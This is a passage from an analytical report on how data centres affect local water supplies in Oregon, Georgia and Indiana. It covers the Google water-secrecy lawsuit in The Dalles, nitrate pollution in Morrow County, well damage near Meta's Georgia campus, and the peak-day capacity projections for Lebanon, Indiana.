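In 2021 Google proposed two more data centre buildings in The Dalles and negotiated a water agreement with the city. *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water the company already used. The city refused to say, arguing that the figure was a trade secret exempt from Oregon's public records law. The Wasco County district attorney ordered the city to release the records, and the city sued the newspaper to block the order. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2021), reported that the council approved the agreement on 8 November 2021, while the lawsuit was still open.

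The city settled the case in December 2022, after 13 months in which Google paid more than $100,000 towards its legal costs. The city released ten years of records and promised to honour future requests. It also agreed to pay $53,000 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had represented the newspaper, and Google covered that too. A month before the settlement, Google had published water figures for its data centres worldwide for the first time. A spokesperson said the timing was probably a coincidence. Ben Townsend, who runs Google's infrastructure strategy, later said the company had been protecting the physical security of critical assets.

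The settlement covered past use. Rogoway says the city still will not release Google's forecasts of its future use, and Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* reported that the volume the city has promised the company was also secret. In WaterWatch's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*, Dave Anderson, the city's public works director at the time, maintains that officials were open about "everything except that water quantity number". Residents would need that number to judge whether the agreement was a good one.

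OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026) reports that local governments are challenging Governor Tina Kotek's pause on data centres in court, and that critics of the industry still object to its non-disclosure agreements.

### Who pays when a large customer arrives

Masley argues that a large customer spreads a utility's fixed costs, which should make each gallon cheaper to supply. He cites a 0.16% fall in the cost per gallon for each 1% of extra output. Google's use in 2024 raised the city's sales by about half, which at that rate would cut the cost of a gallon by about 6%. A large customer may also pay for upgrades directly. Masley adds that most American utilities charge households and businesses separately, so any cost increase a data centre causes should fall mainly on other businesses.

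The Dalles is a good place to test this because its consultants have published detailed forecasts of household bills. *Water System Master Plan and Financial Analysis* (Ginter, Flock and Galardi, 2024), a presentation to the council, puts fixed costs at more than 80% of the system's total. At the commercial rate of $3.61 per thousand gallons, Google's water in 2024 would have cost about $1.6 million, roughly a quarter of the $6.5 million the utility collects from its customers.

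Under the 2021 agreement, Google also committed about $28.5 million to water and sewer works, including two wells, two storage tanks and several pumping stations. One well is part of an aquifer storage and recovery system, which the city uses to pump treated water underground in the wet season and draw it out in the dry season. Townsend (2025) compares the system to a savings account in *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon*. Google (2026) told state officials that the main pumping station has spare capacity for the community's future needs.

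The company also gave the city groundwater rights that came with the site of an old aluminium smelter. These rights allowed up to 3.88 million gallons a day, but Anderson says the city received only some of them. Google estimates that the deal leaves the community more than 100 million extra gallons a year after cooling the new buildings, a little over a tenth of what all the other customers use. It is fair to ask whether the aquifer can bear more pumping, since its level fell so fast in the 1950s that the state declared a critical groundwater area in 1959. A local water official attributes its later recovery partly to the smelter's closure in 2000. The city expects to put more water into the aquifer than it takes out.

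Household rates did not change between 2014 and February 2025, while Google's water use more than tripled. A household paid $55.30 a month for up to 10,000 gallons, so inflation made its water cheaper each year. The city was also putting off repairs, so the flat rates may not show that the argument holds. Ginter and colleagues found that the city's rates left less than $0.5 million a year for construction, when the system needed about $13 million a year.

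The city now plans to spend about $259 million over 20 years. The bill for a typical household, which uses 8,000 gallons a month, should reach about $81 in 2030 and $152 in 2044. With inflation at 3% a year, $152 in 2044 would be worth about $84 in 2024 money, so the real increase is closer to 50% than to a tripling. Officials say they would have to do much of the work even without another data centre. The treatment plant is about 75 years old, and the main pipes are nearly 80.

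Ginter and colleagues forecast the 2041 bill under four sets of assumptions. They varied industrial growth and the $3 million a year that the city could put into the water system from its Strategic Investment Program (SIP), a tax agreement under which Google pays local government.

| Monthly household base rate in 2041 | With $3 million a year of SIP money | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High industrial growth | $125 | $145 |
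| Low industrial growth | $151 | $174 |

High growth and SIP money would both lower bills, and together they would save a household $49 a month. The city says it needed 7.3% more revenue from rates in 2025, and would have needed 23–27% more without Google's money.

These forecasts are the best evidence for the large-buyer argument, but they favour it because all four appear to assume the same building programme, even though industry is a reason for part of that programme. In a separate list of projects worth $225.5 million, the consultants assigned 46% of the cost to growth. The city expects commercial and industrial demand to rise from 2.6 MGD in 2024 to 5.7 MGD in 2044, and household demand to rise only slightly. Without the commercial and industrial growth, the city could build less, but the presentation has no forecast for a smaller programme.

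The SIP money is also a substitute for taxes. Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, found that Google's agreements cut the property tax on its data centres by 92%. Whether a resident sees $3 million a year as generous depends on whether they think Google should pay full tax or would have built elsewhere without the tax cut. Richard Mays, the mayor, told the council in 2021 that the tax and water agreements "were closely related".

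Households were also paying slightly more than their share. Ginter and colleagues calculated that rates based on the cost of serving each group would have charged households $51.51 a month instead of $55.30, with businesses and industry making up the difference. They also proposed charging new industrial customers a one-time $12.94 per gallon of peak-day capacity. A new factory that took 1 million gallons on its busiest day would owe about $13 million. At that rate, Google's $28.5 million would cover a peak of 2.2 million gallons a day. Outsiders can't judge whether that is enough without knowing how much water the city promised.

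Masley's claim therefore holds for The Dalles up to 2025, by which time household rates had not risen for a decade. In the years ahead, Google's payments will lower bills compared with the same plan without them, but nobody has shown that households will pay less than they would have in a city without Google. In a draft report on data centres and water, the State of Oregon (2026) observed that data centres often bring water benefits to their host cities, and suggested that cities may need more information and capacity to negotiate those benefits.

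### A larger reservoir on federal land

The Dalles stores its mountain water behind Crow Creek Dam, in the Mount Hood National Forest. The city wants to raise the dam to enlarge the reservoir from about 900 to 3,000 acre-feet, and is seeking 150 acres of the surrounding forest for the project. Cliff Bentz, the area's congressman, sponsored a bill to transfer the land, and the House passed it in December 2025. The bill had not become law by late September 2026, according to *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab* (Hough, 2026), a campaigner's appeal against the bill.

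Opponents say the water is for Google. "Obviously, the great driver of demand for water in The Dalles is Google," says John DeVoe of the environmental group WaterWatch. Mays says that Google "is really not a factor in this at all" and that the city is preparing for a growing population.

The history partly supports the mayor. The city has had plans for a larger reservoir since 1991, well before Google arrived, and its 2006 water plan found that it could raise the dam. But that plan projected a reservoir of 1,970 acre-feet and a need for only 850. In 2020 the city told the US Forest Service that its existing storage would be enough for at least another ten years. A year later Google announced its new buildings and paid for three studies, which concluded that the city had to expand its system to meet future demand.

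The city's 2024 plan also allows for an unnamed industrial user of about 1 million gallons a day, which Anderson says is not Google. But the city forecasts that almost all growth in water demand will come from commerce and industry, so population growth cannot be the main reason for tripling the reservoir. Drought and a less reliable snowpack are better reasons, and would apply without Google.

Data centres' share of national water use does not address local concerns about the Dog River, a small stream that The Dalles diverts into its reservoir. Between August and November the city must leave at least 0.5 cubic feet per second in the river, or about 0.3 million gallons a day. Google's average use in 2024 was nearly four times that, though its water also comes from wells and other streams. The Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs complained in 2016 that the diversion left the upper stretches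 of the river with no water. Threatened salmon and steelhead depend on cold water from the same river basin. Dale McCabe, the city's public works director, says that springs and tributaries refill the Dog River below the diversion.

If Congress transfers the land, the city will be able to raise the dam without a federal permit or the environmental review that goes with it. The 20-year plan includes $17.5 million for the dam and spillway and defers another $59.7 million until after the plan ends, so the forecast of a $152 bill leaves out most of the cost of the enlargement.

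### Nitrate in Morrow County's wells

In Morrow County, farther east along the Columbia, the complaint about data centres concerns water quality. The Port of Morrow, a public body that runs industrial parks, collects wastewater from food processors, Amazon data centres and an ethanol plant. The port sends this nitrogen-rich water to farms, which spread it on their fields. For years it sent too much, even in winter, when the fields could not absorb it, and nitrate, a nitrogen compound, seeped into the groundwater.

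Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* that the Oregon Health Authority has found unsafe levels of nitrate in at least 634 household wells since 2024. Some have nearly ten times the federal limit. Too much nitrate is dangerous for infants, and long exposure can lead to cancer and thyroid disease. Many of the people who depend on these wells are Latino and have low incomes.

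Evaporative cooling concentrates the nitrate already in the water, as it does minerals, but adds none. If a data centre takes in 1,000 litres of water with 5 milligrams of nitrate per litre, half the federal drinking-water limit of 10, and evaporates 750 litres, all 5 grams of nitrate remain in the other 250 litres. That water leaves the site with 20 milligrams per litre, twice the limit. A farm that spreads it puts the same 5 grams on its fields as it would have with the original 1,000 litres, but with a quarter of the water.

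Amazon's share of the blame depends on whether one counts only the new nitrogen it adds. Cooling brings almost none into the area, but a data centre that draws up nitrate with its water and sends it back through the port is still part of the system that contaminated the wells. Masley estimates Amazon's part at under 1%, and writes that data centres "don't meaningfully pollute the water they use". Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality attributes most of the nitrate to irrigated farms and livestock, according to OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026). This is consistent with a small share for Amazon but doesn't confirm Masley's figure.

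Residents who sued Amazon allege that it "contributed" to the contamination, and have not needed to prove what percentage it caused. According to Top Class Actions, they say that Amazon's data centres produce millions of gallons of high-nitrate wastewater a year, and that the company kept sending it to the port knowing that the port routinely broke its disposal permit. Amazon denies contributing, and its spokesperson, Kylee Yonas, said that the area had groundwater problems "long before we opened our data centers". The state did acknowledge the need for a clean-up more than 30 years ago, and Amazon has operated there only since 2011, but its later discharges could still have made the problems worse. One couple among the plaintiffs found nearly five times as much nitrate in their well as in 1999.

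In March 2026 Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, saying it preferred to spend its resources on the community rather than a long lawsuit. The court has given preliminary approval and will hold a fairness hearing on 12 January 2027, according to *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon* (McNamara, 2026). The money is for extending public water pipes, improving water and wastewater treatment, and deepening private wells to reach cleaner water. Lawyers usually receive 25–30% of such settlements, which would leave about $15 million. One family's complaint put the cost of a deeper well at $24,000. At that price, $15 million would be roughly enough to replace each of the 634 unsafe wells with a deeper one, if none of it went to public projects.

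Amazon (2026) also says that it is investing $400 million in eastern Oregon's water and replenishing nearly four times as much water as its data centres use. Replenishment addresses complaints about the quantity of water, but it would help a family with a contaminated well only if it gave them cleaner water.

Lamb Weston, which makes frozen potato products, has settled the same litigation for $25 million, and Madison Ranches, a large farm, has settled for $6.2 million. Amazon's payment is about 40% of the $51.7 million total, but this does not show its share of the nitrate, because companies also pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The remaining defendants, including the port, are due to go before a jury on 3 May 2027. If the court approves Amazon's settlement, the jury will not have to decide how much of the nitrate was Amazon's.

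## Newton County, Georgia: dry wells beside Meta's data centre

Meta's first data centre in Georgia stands in an industrial park east of Atlanta, on the line between Newton and Morgan counties. It uses about 2% of Newton County's water, and is one of the best-known American examples of a data centre accused of ruining its neighbours' water supply. The neighbours rely on private wells rather than the county's water, and they say the wells turned muddy after Meta started building. A separate dispute began when other companies asked Newton County for more water than it could easily provide.

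### Mud in the wells

Tan's *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, which the *New York Times* published in 2025, tells the story of Beverly and Jeff Morris. In 2016 they bought a house with six acres, about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from the future campus. Meta broke ground in 2018. Within months their dishwasher, washing machine, ice maker and toilet stopped working, and within a year their water slowed to a trickle. Jeff Morris traced the trouble to sediment. The couple replaced most of their appliances in 2019, and again in 2021 and 2024. They have spent $5,000 on the problem and cannot afford $25,000 for a new well.

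Sediment in the plumbing explains the Morrises' dry taps better than an empty aquifer does, since their well still produces some water. *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that they flush their filter every two days and collect the runoff, which ranges in colour from iced tea to used frying oil. Every morning they fetch 55 gallons from a neighbour's house for their two horses.

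Three of their neighbours told Tan of similar trouble. One of them, Chris Wilson, now changes his water filters monthly instead of yearly. In May 2026 WSB-TV (2026) went door to door in the neighbourhood, which is across the county line in Morgan County, and heard mixed accounts. Victor Chafin said his well had always turned a little muddy after rain and was now much worse, but he could not say that Meta was the cause. Another resident's well, across the street, was fine.

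Meta has denied responsibility in increasingly firm terms. In 2025 it said that a study of the Morrises' well had found it "unlikely" that the data centre affected the groundwater. In May 2026 it said that a groundwater study had found no impact on residents. The Morrises and three other families sued around the start of September, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and excavation had disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells. Meta replied that groundwater flows away from the families' land and that the campus has always bought its water from a utility. The suit also names the four-county joint development authority that manages the industrial park.

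No public agency has taken charge of the question. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took a jar of brown water to a hearing in May 2026, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised to look into the reports. It then said in an unsigned letter that neither it nor the state regulates private wells.

The mud is well documented because reporters have seen it, but its cause is inferred from timing and distance. The development authority did not test any wells before construction, so nobody can compare the water before and after. Its spokesman, Ben Sheidler, says the timing could be a coincidence. The timing is also uncertain, because Tan reports both that the trouble began months after the 2018 groundbreaking and that it began soon after Meta cleared an oak forest in 2019. If the first is right, clearing the forest cannot have started the trouble.

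### How building work can damage a well

In this part of Georgia, a layer of clay-rich weathered rock lies over hard bedrock. Rain collects in the upper layer and seeps down into cracks in the rock below. Shallow wells draw water from the upper layer, and deeper ones draw it from the cracks.

A contractor who digs below the water table must pump out groundwater to keep the hole dry, a process called dewatering. This lowers the water table around the site, most of all near the hole. A neighbouring well runs dry if the water falls below its pump, and a smaller drop can stir up settled sediment. Some data centre projects need dewatering, but Tan does not report that Meta's did.

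Engineers sometimes estimate how far the effect reaches with a rule of thumb:

distance in metres ≈ 3,000 × fall in the water table in metres × √(hydraulic conductivity in metres per second)

Hydraulic conductivity measures how easily water moves through the ground. If a contractor lowers the water table by 6 metres, the effect reaches about 57 metres in silty soil, with a conductivity of 0.00001 metres per second, and about 570 metres in clean, coarse sand, with a conductivity of 0.001. Weathered rock in Georgia is usually closer to silt than to sand, so Sheidler has a point when he calls 1,000 feet "a pretty significant distance". But the rule assumes uniform ground. A crack in the bedrock can carry the effect much farther in one direction and leave a closer well unaffected, so one clean well across the street does not rule out damage to others.

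Blasting can loosen the clay that lines these cracks, or shift the cracks themselves. Clearing trees exposes soil to the rain, and muddy runoff can enter a well through a cracked casing or a poor seal at the surface. Runoff would explain why Chafin's water now turns muddy after very little rain. But ageing wells can let in mud even without building work nearby.

Meta's finding about the direction of groundwater flow weakens only part of the families' case. Groundwater flowing from the houses towards the campus would not normally carry silt the other way, but dewatering can lower the water table on every side of a site, vibrations from blasting travel in all directions, and runoff follows the slope of the land. Buying water from a utility also doesn't rebut the claim about excavation, because a contractor can pump out groundwater without using it.

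Newton County's water total would not change if every well in the neighbourhood failed, because the wells are not on the utility's meters and the houses are in another county. The total also leaves out water that contractors pump from excavations, since they do not buy it, and it does not measure the mud the families are complaining about. A data centre with dry cooling needs the same foundations, so building one could damage wells in the same way.

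### Could any large building have done this?

Masley thinks the story has little to do with data centres. He points out that the failures began before the campus was operating, and that the campus was not designed to draw groundwater. He compares the episode to debris from building a bank, and says that building a supermarket, a warehouse or a hospital would pose an equal risk.

AI chips did not muddy the wells. The campus opened in 2020, according to Georgia Tech's *Georgia Is Building for an AI Future That May Not Happen*, two years before ChatGPT, and Georgia's early data centres mainly ran cloud services. The later appliance failures happened after the campus opened, but Meta was still building there until 2024.

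The claim of equal risk is weaker. A supermarket and its car park might cover 20 acres and take a year to build, while Meta spent six years clearing, blasting and building at a site that cost more than $1 billion. A car factory is a fairer comparison. AI also affects how many such sites get built, so a tally of the AI boom's local harms should include construction damage, as it would for a boom in car factories.

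The comparison also has no bearing on whether Meta owes the families anything. If building work damaged their wells, they have lost the same water whether the building is a hospital or a data centre. Masley agrees, and writes that Meta wronged the residents and should compensate them. But he goes further than the evidence in blaming construction entirely, since the *Times* story reports only that Jeff Morris suspected it. If the development authority had tested nearby wells before digging began, the families and Meta would have had much less to argue about.

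### Two per cent or ten per cent

Mike Hopkins, director of the Newton County Water and Sewerage Authority, which supplies Meta, told Tan that the data centre used about 10% of the county's water. Masley and WSB-TV both give 2%. The percentages differ because the sources use different figures for the data centre's water use and for the total they divide it by.

*One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), a joint plan by Newton County, the authority and the city of Covington, lists two Meta campuses. Its planners made one set of projections from what companies said they would need, and a lower set adjusted with recent meter readings. The table gives both for Meta, the drug company Takeda and a factory planned by the electric vehicle maker Rivian. Rivian had postponed the factory, so the planners moved its schedule back by 18 months.

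| Average use in MGD (share of total) | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2035, low | 2035, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, two campuses | 0.39 (2.2%) | 0.52 (2.5%) | 0.39 (1.6%) | 1.00 (2.9%) |
| Takeda | 0.30 (1.7%) | 1.00 (4.9%) | 0.30 (1.2%) | 1.00 (2.9%) |
| Rivian | 0.06 (0.3%) | 0.41 (2.0%) | 2.00 (8.0%) | 4.10 (12.0%) |
| All customers | 17.4 | 20.6 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

These shares support Masley's 2%, and his point that Meta uses water much as other industries do. By 2035 Rivian would use four or five times as much as Meta. But the bottom row includes water that the county sells to its neighbours, including most of Walton County's supply. WSB-TV reports that Meta takes 102,000 gallons a day and that this is 2% of the county's use, which implies a total of only about 5 MGD. Meta's expected 0.52 MGD is about 10% of that, so Hopkins was probably comparing it with what Newton County itself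 uses.

The 102,000 gallons is a quarter of the planners' low figure, and may cover one campus or a later year. Even if Hopkins's 10% is right, the county could supply Meta. Hopkins said relations with the company were good, but complained about the companies that came after it.

### A request for 6 million gallons a day

In 2025 Hopkins said that nine companies had recently applied to build data centres in the county, and he told Tan, "We just don't have the water." Some of the companies wanted as much as 6 million gallons a day, more than the county's total daily use, and several applied under aliases.

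The county's plan suggests that he was right at the time. The main treatment plant had a permit to take an average of 18.2 MGD over the year, and the planners expected demand of 17.4–20.6 MGD in 2025. Covington's old plant could help on days of high demand, but there was little spare capacity to promise new customers. A $125 million expansion, due for completion in early 2027, will raise the yearly average to 27 MGD.

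Whether there will be enough water after that depends on the projection. In the low case, the county will need 20.5 MGD in 2030, which leaves 6.5 MGD, just enough for one of the largest applicants, and the first shortfall comes in 2045. In the high case, it will need 27.6–28.9 MGD in 2030 and will already be short. Tan reported that the county was on track for a deficit by 2030, which is true only in the high case, and Newton County calls those projections worst-case. But the planners finished their work months before Hopkins described the nine applications, and accepting just two of the largest would bring the low-case shortfall forward to about 2030.

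Unlike in many small towns, the first limit here is the reservoir's yearly supply. The expanded plant could meet demand on the busiest days until at least 2030, even in the high case. The authority therefore wants industry to reuse water. It is building a plant that will clean industrial wastewater and return up to 2.1 MGD to factories. Hopkins put the cost of upgrading the authority's recycling facilities at more than $250 million.

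*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) lists a request for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County as a blocked project. In 2025 the authority was still looking for ways to accommodate the applicants, so the refusal may have come later or applied to only one of them.

Requests of this size may also be preliminary. WSB-TV found that developers of the largest data centres proposed in Georgia wanted between 1 and 6 MGD, and that officials had blacked out the water figures in some of the documents it obtained. A presentation by Georgia Water Planning, a state programme, reports that most proposals are now for much less water than officials first feared because developers are choosing closed-loop cooling, though they could still choose full evaporative cooling. A utility that has to order pipes years in advance therefore cannot safely assume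 either type of cooling.

### Who is raising the rates?

Blair Northen, mayor of Mansfield, which buys its water from the county, told Tan that water rates would rise by 33% in two years, compared with the usual 2% a year. Han and colleagues attribute the increase to upgrades for "new industrial-scale water demands and future growth", and add that outside funding could reduce it. Akinade and colleagues link it more directly to data centres, writing that water costs have "soared" since construction began.

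The two papers are not independent evidence. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, worked on both, and the 33% figure in each matches the mayor's forecast.

Masley finds that a typical household's water and sewer bill rose from about $73 a month in 2015 to $85 in 2025. That 16% increase was smaller than the roughly 35% rise in American consumer prices, so the bill fell in real terms. If the 33% rise the mayor forecast applied to the whole bill, it would reach about $113, compared with $88 at the usual rate of increase. But the forecast may cover only Mansfield's water, in which case a household would pay less than $113.

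According to Masley, the authority's budget documents list Meta's second campus as one reason for speeding up construction, along with inflation and an uncertain housing market. He concludes that data centres are one factor among several and that the county would have needed a new treatment facility anyway. The state regulator, Georgia EPD, also cites more than one cause in a notice about a new water main for the authority. It justifies the main, which is about four miles long, by "expected industrial and population growth".

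The county projects that average demand will grow by 7.7 MGD between 2025 and 2035 in the low case and 13.5 MGD in the high case. Factories and other large developments account for 57–67% of that growth, including about a quarter from Rivian and 0–4% from Meta. These figures suggest that Han and colleagues are right that large new customers drive most of the expansion, and that Masley is right that Meta is a small part of it. There is little evidence for blaming data centres in particular, unless the county accepts some of the nine applicants. The planners also list a development called Project Lighthouse, which could take up to 2.5 MGD, but they don't name its industry. If it is a data centre, the industry's share of the growth is much larger than Meta's.

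Data centres can still raise bills if they make a utility build sooner than it had planned. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *The Infrastructure Equation*, a report on a meeting of Georgia experts, warn that sudden demand can force this on utilities, and that residents may pay for it while others benefit. A local development official quoted by Georgia Tech puts property tax from Meta's Stanton Springs campus at about $10 million a year, and according to the families' lawsuit, Meta pays the four counties up to $5 million a year. But this money goes to local governments, and unless they pass some of it to the water authority, households may pay for the pipes through their bills and see the gains only in other services.

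The risk to other water customers also continues after construction ends. Experts interviewed for *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* (Willson, 2026) said it was still unclear how AI was affecting household water bills. Ren told Willson that companies should cover the full cost of the water works they need, because the works last 50 or 60 years and a data centre is designed for 15 or 20. If the campus closes at the end of its design life and nobody replaces it, the remaining customers will have to pay for the spare capacity.

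## Small water systems on the hottest days: Indiana, Wisconsin and western Virginia

Unlike Newton County, many smaller water systems reach their limit first on a single hot day, when the treatment plant and pumps cannot run any faster. A utility has to build for that day, because if customers draw more than the plant can send out, pressure drops and hydrants may fail. Tanks refilled overnight can help for a few hours, but they cannot make up the shortfall through weeks of heat. Lebanon, Indiana, has three tanks that hold a total of 2.75 million gallons. Meta has reserved up to 8 million gallons a day for its campus there, enough to empty the tanks in about eight hours.

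A utility must also set aside water for customers it has agreed to serve that have not yet opened. Its spare capacity is therefore the smaller of what the plant could still produce on the peak day and what the utility has not yet promised. Han and colleagues explain that regulators in California can stop a utility from connecting new customers once it has promised all its capacity, even if existing customers use only 70% of it.

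### Full at two-fifths of capacity

Lebanon, a city of about 16,700 people northwest of Indianapolis, had little or no water left to promise before Meta signed its water agreement. Lebanon Utilities' *Wholesale Water Supply Drinking Water PER Overall Program* (2024), an engineering report, puts the system's capacity at 4.6 million gallons a day (MGD). The utility pumped 702 million gallons in the year to July 2024, an average of 1.9 MGD, but the report describes the water it could still promise as "at or near zero".

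The utility's figures roughly show why. In June 2024, the busiest month, it pumped an average of 2.4 MGD. California's planning rule estimates the peak day by multiplying that average by at least 1.5, which gives 3.6 MGD. The utility had also promised up to 1.35 MGD to a drug factory that Eli Lilly was building, and an average of 0.53 MGD to other developments. The total is nearly 5.5 MGD, more than the treatment plants can produce. Developers with approved plans for another 0.4 MGD had to wait.

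A customer that draws 1 million gallons a day on the hottest 30 days of the year, and nothing otherwise, uses 30 million gallons. That is about 4% of what Lebanon pumps in a year, but on each of those days the customer uses 22% of the city's capacity.

### How sharply data centres' use peaks

Data centre companies rarely publish their peak-day water demand. Han and colleagues compiled it from utility reports, water plans and permits for their March 2026 paper. They do not name the companies, but the records they cite identify most of them.

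| Place | Peaking factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon (Google) | 2.2 | Measured for the part of the water system where Google is the main customer |
| Phoenix, Arizona (a site with cooling towers) | at least 2.2 | Monthly figures for 2019, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Northern Virginia (all data centres) | 3.5–3.7 | Estimate weighted across many sites |
| West Des Moines, Iowa (Microsoft) | at least 6.5 | Monthly figures for 2022–2025, multiplied by 1.5 |
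| Leesburg, Virginia (Microsoft) | about 8 or more | Inferred from the water the town set aside |
| Prince William County, Virginia (all data centres) | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
| Wisconsin (Microsoft) | about 30 | Planned |

The combined demand of a utility's other customers usually peaks at 1.5 to 2.5 times its average. Han and colleagues conclude that data centres' peak demand often reaches 6 times their average and sometimes exceeds 10 times. The evidence that it often reaches 6 times is fair, though much of it comes from monthly figures that they scaled up, and the only value above 10 is a planned figure.

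That plan also shows how a peaking factor can mislead. Microsoft asked for 0.7 MGD in Wisconsin to cool its non-AI servers but expected to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, because the cool climate meant it would need evaporative cooling for at most 480 hours a year. Cutting winter use raises a site's peaking factor without making the utility's job harder, since the utility has to build for 0.7 MGD either way.

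Microsoft uses so much water in West Des Moines in summer that it was the water works' largest customer over the whole of 2024 and 2025. In 2022 the water works said it would consider more data centres only if they could significantly reduce their peak use.

### From kilowatt-hours to 1,451 million gallons a day

Han and colleagues use these factors to project how much new capacity American data centres will need by 2030. Their method has five steps, which give the following figures if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level:

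1. They project that the computers will use 400–722 billion kWh in 2030. The growth rates come from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose forecast ends in 2028, and they extend it by two years.
2. They multiply by the water that data centres consumed per kWh in 2024. This was 0.55 litres for five large technology companies and 0.65 for seven colocation firms, which rent out space in data centres.
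3. They divide by the share of water that evaporates, a little under 80%, to get withdrawals of 81–147 billion gallons a year, or 223–402 MGD.
4. They multiply by a peaking factor of 4.5, which gives 1,003–1,809 MGD.
5. They subtract the 306–357 MGD that data centres already needed in 2024.

The result is 697–1,451 MGD of new capacity. Data centres would need less if they used water more efficiently:

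| Water use per kWh, 2024–2030 | New capacity needed (MGD) | Value of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 697–1,451 | $7–58 billion |
| Falls 5% a year | 431–972 | $4–39 billion |
| Falls 10% a year | 227–604 | $2–24 billion |

Han and colleagues put the value "on the order of $10 billion". They reviewed 17 water projects costing $6–86 million per MGD and settled on a range of $10–40 million per MGD. The result is not a forecast of actual spending, because some of the capacity may already exist. It is also less than 5% of the $1.3 trillion that American water and sewer systems need over 20 years, according to federal surveys, so the national total looks modest here too.

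They compare the new capacity with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 MGD. This gives a sense of scale, but the capacity figure adds up peaks that fall on different days in different states, while New York's figure is an average. On an average day in 2030, data centres nationwide would withdraw less than half as much water as New York uses.

The peaking factor is the weakest input, and the projection is proportional to it. Han and colleagues took the estimate for Northern Virginia and added a 25% safety margin to get 4.5. With a factor of 3, the new capacity would be about 465–967 MGD. A factor of 4.5 may be too high for 2024's mix of sites. One company accounts for 73% of the water that the five technology companies consumed, and it relies mostly on cooling towers, which have low peaking factors. If that company's demand peaks at 2.5 times its average and the others' at 6.5, the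 average weighted by water is about 3.6, which would lower the projection for the technology companies by a fifth.

The 10% scenario's low figure of 227 MGD, by contrast, is probably an underestimate. Companies cut their annual water use largely by evaporating water only in hot weather, which raises the peaking factor, but Han and colleagues keep it at 4.5.

Han and colleagues' evidence on utilities' spare capacity is older. The most recent national survey, by the EPA, dates from 2006 and found that systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 MGD more than they needed on their peak day. Han and colleagues argue that little has changed, because utilities tend to expand only in step with their populations, but more efficient toilets and washing machines may have freed some capacity. A newer report found that more than half of California's urban suppliers had no annual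 surplus, but California is dry, and an annual surplus is not the same as spare capacity on the peak day. These limitations weaken the claim that most utilities could not supply data centres, which has to be checked utility by utility, but they do not affect the projection of what data centres will need.

### Lebanon, Indiana: 8 MGD by 2031

Meta's campus is in the LEAP district, an industrial park of about 9,500 acres that Indiana's economic development agency created to attract large employers. The campus's water request grew quickly. IBJ's *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says* reported that Meta would receive 500,000 gallons a day for its first phase. The November 2025 agreement, which names Orla, LLC, allows for 8 million gallons a day at full size, sixteen times as much.

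Eight million gallons a day (MGD) is about 0.02% of what American public water systems withdraw, and 1.7 times what Lebanon's system can produce. Akinade and colleagues calculated that a single data centre would evaporate between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's peak-day capacity, depending on which of ten American sites it was at. The top figure is probably Lebanon's, since 77% of 8 MGD is 134% of Lebanon's 4.6 MGD capacity.

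The city had few other sources of water. More wells nearby might yield 1 or 2 MGD, a neighbouring utility declined to sell any, and a new reservoir would take 20 to 25 years. Lebanon therefore chose to buy water from Citizens Energy Group, the Indianapolis utility, which plans to deliver up to 2 MGD in 2027, 10 MGD in 2028 and 25 MGD by 2031. Citizens' part of the work, including some 52 miles of pipe, costs about $560 million. Han and colleagues add $225 million for Lebanon's existing systems and $350 million to expand its wastewater plant, for a total of over $1.1 billion.

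Meta did not cause most of that. Lebanon had discussed buying water from Citizens for over ten years, and the programme began in 2024, when Lilly's factory had already taken most of the remaining supply. The mayor, Matt Gentry, said in The Bond Buyer's *Bonds in the works to bring water to Indiana industrial development* that Lilly's demand "didn't leave a lot of remainder". Masley's comparison of data centres with other large industries applies well here.

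Meta will use its reserved capacity less steadily than Lilly. One of Lilly's agreements reserves 1.68 MGD for an average use of 1.58 MGD, so Lilly will use nearly all of that capacity throughout the year. Meta's agreement lists an average of 4 MGD, half its peak of 8 MGD. Han and colleagues doubt that it will use even that much. Meta's existing American data centres withdraw 0.20 litres per kWh, and at that rate a 1,000 MW campus would average 1.27 MGD, making the peak 6.3 times the average. They suspect the 4 MGD is a placeholder that keeps Meta's options open.

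Their inference matters for paying off the loans, though not for the size of the pipes. If Lebanon charges mainly by the gallon, a customer that averages 1.27 MGD brings in about a third as much revenue as one that averages 4 MGD, for the same 8 MGD of capacity. Masley's point about sharing fixed costs therefore applies much better to Lilly than to Meta.

Meta says it will pay the full cost of its water and wastewater service and invest more than $120 million in Lebanon's water infrastructure. Han and colleagues value the capacity set aside for Meta at about $270 million. The two figures are compatible if Meta's bills cover the difference over time.

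The utilities promise that existing customers will not pay. Citizens Energy Group has financed its part with state loans for which it is not liable, and Lebanon Utilities expects to repay the loans from sewer charges inside the LEAP district. But the Indiana Finance Authority's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), which covers a $71.7 million phase of Lebanon's own pipes, notes that user rates "may need to be analyzed" to see whether they must change to repay the loan. That may be standard wording, but if the district's customers buy less water than planned, the state's loan programme or someone else will have to cover the loss.

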